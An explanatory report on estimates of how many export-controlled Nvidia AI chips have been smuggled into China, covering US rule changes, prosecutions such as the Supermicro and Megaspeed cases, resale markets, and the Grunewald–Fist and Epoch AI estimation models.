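# Estimates of export-controlled AI chips smuggled into China

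## What counts as a smuggled AI chip, and why is there no direct count?

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China, and the published ranges are very wide. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates 290,000 to 1.6 million in total through the end of 2025, though in a different unit.

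The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many multiplications in parallel. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market, and all the evidence of smuggling Grunewald and Fist had found by mid-2025 concerned its products. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China on national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs and enforces the restrictions.

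A smuggled chip is an AI chip that someone has physically moved into mainland China in breach of those controls. BIS has changed the rules so often that the same chip may be contraband or a legal import depending on when it crossed the border and, since 2026, on where it was shipped from.

### How the rules decide what is contraband

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 4,800 (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). TPP is peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip is working on. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, scores a little under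 16,000.

The rule covered the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, but it only applied to chips that reached both limits. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, which had basically the same silicon but slower links to other chips, and sold them lawfully in China until October 2023. BIS then dropped the link-speed test, which had proved too easy to get round, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts. BIS also added a measure of performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip). Under the revised test, a chip falls in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. This change banned the A800 and H800 too. BIS extended the controls to 43 more countries with strong ties to China as well, to make it harder to route chips through them.

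Nvidia's next design for the Chinese market was the H20, a much slower chip from the same Hopper generation as the H100. It sold legally until April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence. An H20 that arrived in May without a licence was contraband, even though it would have been a normal purchase in March. The US government lifted the restriction in July, and the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

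In December 2025 the US government agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, a Hopper chip it had until then kept out of the country, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. Under the rule that put this into effect, published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), exporters still need a licence, but BIS now weighs each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so an application to send an H200 on to China from another country, such as Malaysia, still faces a presumption of refusal. Two identical H200s in the same Shanghai server room can therefore differ in legal status, and only their paperwork would show the difference. *What's going on with Jensen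 Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the government allowed the sales.

The most recent change concerns chips that never enter China. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that from 19 November an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 750 H100s, across one site or several linked ones. Data centers that already serve such customers above that level have 90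 days to obtain a licence. In the same rule, BIS added a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, in which somebody redirects to China a chip sold for use in another country. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt.

### Lawful stock and rented chips

A restricted chip in a Chinese data center was therefore not necessarily smuggled. Chinese companies could import the A100 until October 2022, and Grunewald and Fist point out that the A100s in the first press reports of smuggling, in 2023, could have come from stockpiles. The H100 is much better evidence of smuggling because Nvidia launched it after the controls had come into force, so Chinese buyers could never import it freely. The same is true of the newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300.

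A smuggling total should also exclude chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of one such chip, the H20, between its introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025. Many commentators took the V3 and R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that the controls had failed. DeepSeek developed those models on another of these chips, the H800, which it had bought before October 2023.

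With remote access, the chips stay outside China and Chinese customers use them over a network. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Before the November 2026 rule this was generally legal, Grunewald explains, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. US officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up inside China, which would be smuggling. Megaspeed categorically denies this. Remote access and smuggling are easy to confuse because the same company can do both, and servers rented out in Malaysia one month can be shipped to China the next. Epoch AI leaves remote access out of its smuggling estimate. Remote access that breaks the new rule still isn't smuggling, because a data center operator in Malaysia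 who breaks it has violated export controls but the chips are still in Malaysia.

### An open market inside China

Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips within China, even if they were exported without the licence that American law requires. GamersNexus travelled through Asia to investigate the trade for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), found middlemen, users and repair shops willing to talk, and concluded that in China "it's just a market". Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers on three ordinary Chinese websites (Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao). Public institutions also buy openly. The university purchases in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) include a contract that Minzu University of China awarded for a facial recognition server.

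Smugglers have good reason to hide how chips reach China, but the vendors and brokers who resell them there have to be visible enough to attract customers. An outsider can therefore count vendors and ask what they have in stock. But their answers are not sales records. Some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and the biggest buyers are unlikely to shop on a public forum when they can negotiate with a supplier further up the supply chain.

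### Chips, H100-equivalents and dollars

Even a complete count of smuggled chips would give an A100, which was already on sale in 2022, the same weight as a much faster B200 from the Blackwell generation. Epoch AI therefore converts each model into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same computing speed on 8-bit numbers. A B200 counts for about 2.5 H100e and an A100 for about 0.3. A shipment of 1,000 chips, half H100s and half B200s, comes to about 1,750 H100e (500 + 1,250).

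The choice of unit can change which case looks bigger. If one smuggler moves 1,000 A100s and another moves 200 B200s, the first has moved five times as many chips but less computing power (300 H100e versus 500).

Ranking cases by dollar value can also change their order. Epoch AI's list includes an alleged diversion of about 5,600 H100s, valued at $140 million, and a broker's reported dealings in fewer chips, 4,800, valued at $180 million. Some dollar figures in such lists are manufacturers' prices and others are what buyers in China paid, which Epoch AI thinks could be one and a half to two times as much. A comparison that mixes the two can be off by a factor of two.

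The choice of unit matters most for the H20. Those $18 billion of lawful imports amounted to only about 220,000 H100e, because Nvidia had cut the chip's computing speed to satisfy the rules. In the largest American prosecution to date, the allegedly diverted servers were worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The lawful H20 trade was therefore about seven times the size of that one alleged scheme in dollars, but only about one and a half times its size in computing speed. H100e doesn't account for memory size or bandwidth, which matter a good deal for AI work. It is still the best of the three units for estimating how much computing power China has gained, while a chip count is closer to what an inspector or a customs officer would see.

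### Where the sellers lose sight of a chip

Nvidia typically sells GPUs to partners such as Supermicro rather than to the companies that will use them. The partners build the GPUs into servers, usually eight to a machine, and sell the servers to AI companies and cloud providers, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Nvidia knows what each partner bought. It often negotiates large orders together with the partner and the buyer, so it may also know who the buyer is, but it may not know this for smaller orders further down the chain. The server maker knows its own customer, but if that customer is a distributor, the server maker's records may not show who received the servers after that.

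The distributor knows who paid, and smugglers concentrate their effort at this point. Grunewald and Fist describe the usual method. A broker sets up a shell company in a third country, generally in East or Southeast Asia, which costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days. The broker may give the company a website and an email address, and may rent space in a local data center so that the servers are there if Nvidia sends someone to check. Some weeks later the servers leave for China, perhaps through Hong Kong and perhaps labeled as something like tea or toys. Everyone upstream still has an accurate record of a sale to a company in, for instance, Malaysia, but the record doesn't show that the servers went on to China. The vendor in China knows what he has sold, but he often buys from several distributors and has no reason to track where each of them got the goods.

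In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas splits the smuggling route into four stages (procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from the port and transshipment) and identifies eleven tactics that smugglers could use. He argues that people have underestimated the trade because they look at the tactics one at a time and miss how they combine. His argument is a reason to suspect that the total is larger, but it doesn't provide an estimate.

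The sellers could find out more than they do. According to C4ADS, BIS regulations require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and the remaining gaps in enforcement are among the intermediaries. Grunewald and Fist emphasize incentives more. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know about a diversion, but it is reportedly reluctant to. Investigating customers closely may therefore turn up things a company would have to act on, which it can avoid by doing only the legal minimum. The companies reject the suggestion that they tolerate the trade. Nvidia has said that illicit sales "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", and Supermicro has said that it follows all US export control requirements.

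### What BIS can see

BIS's licence records don't cover smuggled chips, because smugglers don't apply for licences. The agency also had no register of where chips went after a lawful sale abroad. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist were still proposing that exporters be required to notify it when controlled chips left the country or changed hands overseas.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few staff to look for smuggled chips. By one count, it had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025. One of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which many of the reported smuggling routes run. BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers in-house as of May 2024. Its 2024 enforcement budget, which covered every kind of controlled good, was $55 million, less than half the price of a single $120 million order of H100s that a company in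 eastern China reportedly placed through a broker in Malaysia. Inside China, where an inspector could in principle read serial numbers off the machines, Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS may investigate.

Outside researchers provide some of the missing information. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. This kind of research can show that a route exists, but not how many chips travel along it. Researchers who traced Western chips into Russian weapons had better evidence, because Ukrainian soldiers collected the hardware from the battlefield and investigators could examine it. Smuggled GPUs run in locked data centers in China, where anyone who helps a foreign researcher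 count them risks retribution from the state.

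## What do prosecutions, audits and press investigations establish?

The best evidence comes from American criminal cases, because investigators can obtain shipping records, private messages and sometimes the chips themselves. Auditors and journalists have described larger quantities than most court cases, but with weaker evidence. Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of that total, and neither has gone to trial.

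### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Supermicro's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1" in the court papers, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped the servers to Taiwan and then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

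Prosecutors expressly trace only part of this to China, at least $510 million worth of servers that went there between late April and mid-May 2025. They are less exact about the rest, but Epoch AI notes that they allege Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it was buying and that most of the servers went on to China.

The case also shows how an audit can go wrong. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replica servers in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Supermicro's own auditors visited in August 2025, and the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At eight GPUs each, that is about 17,000 chips that the audit listed as present but prosecutors say had already left. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly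 used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the replicas, and a surveillance camera filmed them.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that the scheme existed, but a plea to conspiracy doesn't in itself establish how many servers reached China.

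### Smaller American cases

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling H100s and H200s. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of chips over about seven months. That total includes attempted exports, and Epoch AI, going by the plea deal, counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy more than 5,000.

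A BIS agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) helps to explain the gap. It describes a Houston company, evidently Hao Global, that bought at least $60 million of GPUs from one American supplier. Shipping records show that those GPUs went to China, some through Singapore and Malaysia. Spread over 1,776 chips, $60 million comes to about $34,000 each, which is a plausible price, so the affidavit and the plea deal may well describe the same goods.

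The wider investigation led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. At a New Jersey warehouse, agents watched workers cover Nvidia's name with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company the agents believe is fake. BIS then took the GPUs. According to Fox, the intended recipient thought an undercover agent had stolen them, and a conspirator offered $1 million for their release. Prosecutors have charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, and The Wire China reports that both pleaded not guilty.

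A Florida case that prosecutors announced in November 2025 is much smaller. The US Department of Justice accuses four people of conspiring from September 2023 to export Nvidia GPUs to China. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a real estate deal. The four allegedly exported 400 A100s in two shipments, and law enforcement stopped two later ones (Fortune, 2025). The 400 A100s equal 126 H100e, less than a thousandth of the total on Epoch AI's list.

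The newest large case has only reached the charging stage. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California. The US Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment over servers he allegedly sent to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Lui allegedly routed servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with false papers about who would use them, and that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. One $7.6 million order of 27 servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a conspirator later told a Malaysian official that a buyer in China had them. Kovar asked Lui and EarthMade for comment but reached only a recorded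 message.

### Why the cases don't add up to a minimum

The Supermicro, EarthMade and Hao Global cases total almost $3 billion at face value. That total can't be treated as a minimum for smuggling into China, because it includes goods that prosecutors have not specifically traced there. They have traced about $870 million: $510 million in the Supermicro case, $300 million in the EarthMade case and $60 million in the Houston affidavit.

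Even the $870 million could shrink, because charges can fail. EconoTimes reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of five American cases. Some attempts also fail before any chips move. In a separate Supermicro-server case, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* includes Nvidia's response that the would-be smugglers failed its checks and got no GPUs from Nvidia.

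Prosecutors in Taiwan have published a breakdown of how many servers reached China and how many did not, which the American cases mostly lack. In August 2026 they charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro staff, in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 of the servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, while the other 56 never left Taiwan. If each server held eight chips, about 590 chips arrived and about 450 did not. Counting all 130 servers as smuggled would overstate the number that reached China by about three-quarters. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Supermicro said its cooperation had led to the arrest of the two employees, who no longer work there.

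These cases leave out undetected smuggling, which is probably a larger source of error than overcounting within the cases. Their sum could therefore overstate what the people involved moved and still be far below the true total.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand

Nvidia's revenue from Singapore is often cited in discussions of smuggling, but it doesn't measure how many chips went on to China. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore based on where it sent its bills. Many customers have their invoices sent to Singapore and the hardware delivered elsewhere, and Nvidia put actual shipments to Singapore at under 2 percent of revenue.

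In Malaysia, by contrast, chips really do arrive for local data centers, but import records don't show whether they stay.

In early 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the final destination of servers worth $390 million. This appears to be the Aperia case. Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, and according to Grunewald, its chief executive is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI's list has a $250 million entry for Aperia and a $140 million entry for the alleged diversion of 5,600 H100s. These add up to exactly $390 million, so adding the Singapore case as a separate entry would probably count the same servers twice.

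Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, writes that the buyer in the Supermicro case was reportedly OBON, a little-known Bangkok firm that received at least about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would take over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, a large share of the few hundred megawatts in all of Thailand. It is therefore unlikely that all of the servers were running in Thailand, though this doesn't show where they went.

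### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. About 50,000 were missing. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

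Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many it found in the additional warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods. This administrative decision doesn't establish that any particular chip went to China.

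Epoch AI lists the 50,000 missing chips as about 111,000 H100e, because most of them seem to have been Blackwells. If Nvidia is right about the second count, nearly all of that entry should be removed, and the total falls from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000. If one then counts only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that prosecutors expressly trace to China, and assumes the same mix of chips as in the rest of the scheme, the total falls to about 59,000.

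That is a very strict reading, and there are reasons to doubt Nvidia's second count. The company has published no breakdown by site, and the Supermicro case suggests that counting boxes or stickers is not enough. A convincing audit would match serial numbers on working machines to Nvidia's sales records. It is also unclear why a rental company would leave 50,000 chips in warehouses when they cost about $1.7 billion at the average price Megaspeed paid, although some may have been waiting for installation.

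C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. These possible ties are a reason to investigate the company further, but they are not evidence about the missing chips.

The largest figure from any press investigation also involves Megaspeed. The Information reported that a senior executive at the company had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in chip shipments through Chinese companies, and that these companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It cited two people who know her. If that is right, this one network moved almost as many chips as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in total in 2025 (a median of 280,000).

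Grunewald points out that nobody knows how many of the 240,000 chips are also counted in Megaspeed's own purchases. If they include all 136,000 of those, only about 104,000 are additional. Some of the chips may also never have entered China. The Information's sources said that Megaspeed either rented its chips to Chinese customers from Southeast Asia or shipped them into China, but did not say how many it rented out and how many it shipped. Any chips it only rented out would not count as smuggled.

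### Sellers and prices inside China

Reporters in China have mostly found sellers rather than shipments. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. Many said they had dozens of chips each month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips, and spoke to 11. The two papers covered the same market at almost the same time, so their counts probably include many of the same sellers and should not be added together.

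Some sellers also described particular deals. One told the New York Times about a $103 million shipment of about 2,000 chips. The Information reported that a Chinese electrical appliance company had ordered 2,400 H100s through a broker for $120 million, an order so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation.

Reports often give the total value of the chips but not their number, which can then only be estimated by dividing the value by a price per chip. Deals with both figures show what that price might be.

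| Deal or total | Chips | Value | Dollars per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times shipment, 2024 | about 2,000 | $103 million | about 51,500 |
| The Information, appliance company's order | 2,400 | $120 million | 50,000 |
| Another broker on Epoch AI's list | 4,800 | $230 million | about 47,900 |
| EarthMade order (27 servers, assuming eight chips each) | 216 | $7.6 million | about 35,200 |
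| Megaspeed's imports | 136,000 | $4.6 billion | about 33,800 |
| The Information, shipments through Chinese companies | 240,000 | $7.5 billion | about 31,300 |

Buyers in China paid about $50,000 a chip in 2024, including the server, while companies that bought outside China paid about $35,000. A billion dollars would therefore buy about 20,000 chips at the Chinese price, or almost 29,000 at the price outside China. Newer chips cost more, so the number also depends on which chips were sold.

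Some published chip counts were calculated by dividing a dollar value by an assumed price. Epoch AI probably did this for its two Singapore entries, which both work out at exactly $25,000 a chip. Those counts can't serve as independent evidence of what chips cost.

The Financial Times published the biggest estimate for the resale market. It reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion of restricted chips had reached China in about three months, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of that. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming that just over half were B200s.

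Many of these may be the same chips that appear in the Supermicro indictment. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors trace to China left in the first weeks of the same period, and the Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro machines as popular on the black market. Prices inside China are one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, so those servers would sell there for between $765 million and just over $1 billion, which could account for nearly everything the Financial Times found. The actual overlap is probably smaller, because the newspaper also described Dell and Asus machines and other reporters have documented smaller smugglers with their own suppliers. The published reports don't show how much of the billion is separate from the servers in the indictment.

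### Records from buyers

Chinese government procurement records cover fewer chips but are firmer evidence, because they come from the recipients. C4ADS searched records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Companies without credentials sold the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At $35,000 to $50,000 a chip, that is only about 270 to 380 chips.

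C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips named in the documents. A university that buys "a server" without listing the parts would not show up, and private companies don't have to publish their purchases in the same way.

Companies occasionally disclose evidence of banned chips when they raise money. Grunewald, citing a Bloomberg report, describes Chinese financing filings which indicate that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. A drone distributor owns the servers, and its supplier was part of an online liquor business. Moonshot disputes the filings.

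## How do researchers get from known cases to a total?

Researchers estimate a total by multiplying the few things somebody has observed, such as the number of vendors or the size of an alleged scheme, by guesses about the rest. Their estimates have gone from hundreds of chips for 2023 to hundreds of thousands for 2025.

### The first forecasts

In October 2023 there was little evidence beyond reports of small-scale selling in Shenzhen and a video of someone with four H100s. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected hundreds of controlled chips to enter China that year, with a 95 percent interval of 25 to 5,000. Fist and Grunewald then wrote a shorter paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They gave the same best guess but thought the low thousands were plausible.

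Both papers also estimated how many chips smugglers could obtain if they tried to smuggle on a large scale. Grunewald and Aird described two methods. Smugglers could set up many shell companies that each bought a few chips from distributors, which might yield 1,500 chips in 2025. Or they could run a few real cloud companies as fronts and order in bulk, which might yield 14,000. Their overall estimate for 2025 was 5,500, with an interval of 150 to 200,000. This was lower than the bulk-buying figure partly because they suspected that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks.

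Grunewald and Fist later summarized their 2023 forecast as a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled into China in 2024 if a concerted smuggling effort began. In June 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, more than eleven times as many. Nobody had counted the chips in the meantime, but reporters had found dozens of vendors in China, and Grunewald and Fist used those vendors as the starting point for their new model.

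### The 2025 model

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, combines the values into a total, and repeats this many times to show how widely the totals vary. Grunewald and Fist kept the two methods from 2023 as separate pathways.

Pathway one multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 vendors, and the true number could plausibly be half or double that. The model therefore uses a 90 percent interval of 38 to 150, meaning a range that the estimator thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true number. Each vendor sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average.

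Pathway two has between one and ten front companies posing as cloud providers. Each buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverts 40 to 99 percent of them to China. These ranges mostly come from reasoning about what smugglers could do without being caught. The upper limit on purchases is 100,000 because larger orders tend to attract press coverage. A front company might have to keep up to about half its chips, since a data center with no customers and a very low electricity bill would look suspicious.

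The simulation assigns a 75 percent chance to pathway one alone, 20 percent to both pathways together, and 5 percent to the whole framework being wrong.

Pathway one can be worked out by hand. When the top of a range is many times its bottom, a reasonable midpoint is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. That gives about 75 vendors selling about 130 chips a month each, or 1,560 a year, for a total of about 118,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist don't present this calculation, but the result is close to their median, and the runs that include pathway two probably explain most of the difference.

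They do write that the news reports they collected imply an average of only about 200 chips per vendor a year. Replacing 1,560 with 200 lowers the total to about 15,000. Two hundred a year is about 17 a month, which is the bottom of the model's range.

The total could be higher. One reported deal was for 4,800 chips, which is what 24 vendors would sell in a year at the press average. Many of the Wall Street Journal's vendors spoke of dozens of chips a month. If the average were three dozen, 75 vendors would sell about 32,000 chips a year. Large professional smugglers may also have avoided reporters. But as Grunewald and Fist acknowledge, reporters are more likely to hear about big orders than small ones, which could make the press average too high.

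The volume per vendor therefore affects the total most. It also produces most of the uncertainty, since its range spans a factor of almost 60, compared with a factor of four for the number of vendors. Grunewald and Fist say in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but their model supports only the weaker claim they make elsewhere, that the number was more likely than not above 100,000.

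The weights look less convincing now than they did in 2025, because the largest alleged schemes look more like pathway two, bulk buying, than pathway one. Pathway two brings in about 63,000 chips a year at its geometric midpoints, and Megaspeed and the front company in the Supermicro case each bought tens of thousands a year. Nvidia could not at first find 37 percent of the chips bought by Megaspeed, which denies smuggling. That figure is just below the model's range for the diverted share. Much of this buying happened in 2025, so it doesn't show that the weights were wrong for 2024, but a model of later years should probably give bulk buying more than a one-in-five chance.

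### The check from online listings

Grunewald and Fist also tried to estimate the size of the market from their 132 online listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba said how much stock they had, an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server seller and 400 per card seller. Applying these averages to all the listings gives 68,400 and 30,000 GPUs, a total of 98,400, which is close to the implied stock of 100,000 H100s that the paper reports for December 2024. A Chinese start-up founder had separately told the Financial Times that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China.

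The agreement with the model is weaker support than it looks. Grunewald and Fist call the stock data "patchy and likely unreliable" and treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists. The stock estimate extrapolates from a few sellers' claims, and several brokers may be advertising the same servers. Stock on one date also doesn't determine a year's sales. If vendors sell out every month, 100,000 chips in stock would imply sales of over a million a year, but if most of the stock doesn't exist, sales could be tiny.

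### Epoch AI's two routes to a total

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimated the total in two ways, from chips leaving the legitimate supply chain (diversion) and from chips on sale in China (resale), and averaged the results.

The diversion estimate starts from the 282,000 H100e in publicly alleged cases. Epoch AI first allows for doubt about particular cases by assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers went to China, along with between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, keeping a median of 80 percent. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light, which has a median of about 25 percent.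 The result is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A rough calculation shows how much the total depends on the assumed detection rate. Taking the middle of the range for both large cases reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000, and the discount reduces that to about 153,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25 percent gives about 610,000, somewhat above the published median. A rate of 10 percent would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent would give about 190,000.

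No study has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it cites as 25 percent and 33 percent. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. The Supermicro indictment, which covers two years of purchases, supports this argument. But tax authorities receive regular returns from the people they are checking, whereas BIS has few people looking for smuggled chips, so the true rate could be well below 25 percent. It could also be well above 25 percent if a few huge schemes make up most of the trade and are hard to hide.

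Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the rate, 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. Their medians are almost the same, so the central estimate hardly changes, but the low end does. In the rough calculation, it rises from 190,000 H100e at a rate of 80 percent to about 255,000 at 60 percent.

If researchers divide by a fixed rate of 25 percent and apply the discount, a newly reported scheme of 10,000 H100e adds 32,000 to the total. But the discovery also means that a larger share of smuggling has come to light, which is a reason to raise the rate. After Epoch AI compiled its list, The Information reported that 240,000 chips had moved through one network. Adding all of them without changing the rate would raise the estimate by almost 770,000 chips, before allowing for overlap with Megaspeed. If Nvidia really has found the missing Megaspeed chips, however, the diversion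 estimate falls by nearly 30 percent.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells, as Grunewald and Fist did. It uses their range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It also uses their range for sales per vendor, restated as 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which was the weakest input in the older model. For the months when the United States was blocking H20 sales, it raises the upper limit to 40,000 chips a year to allow for sellers as big as Gate of the Era.

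The new model clearly improves on how the older one handled sales volumes. The older model drew a single average volume for all vendors, which Epoch AI considers unrealistically uncertain. Drawing each vendor's sales separately would understate the uncertainty, because high and low draws would largely cancel out. The new model combines a shock that affects the whole market with separate variation for each vendor. It then scales the total up on the assumption that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

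### What the averaging does

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion side, because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is still 660,000, closer to the other side's 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000. This is because both sides have a long tail of very high results, and when the simulation averages a draw from each, a very high draw raises the average by more than a very low one reduces it.

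Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval. The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom for diversion and ten times for resale, but only five and a half times for the combined estimate. An extremely low average requires low draws from both estimates at once, which rarely happens if they are independent. If each run of the simulation had instead picked one estimate at random, the interval would have stayed about as wide as the originals.

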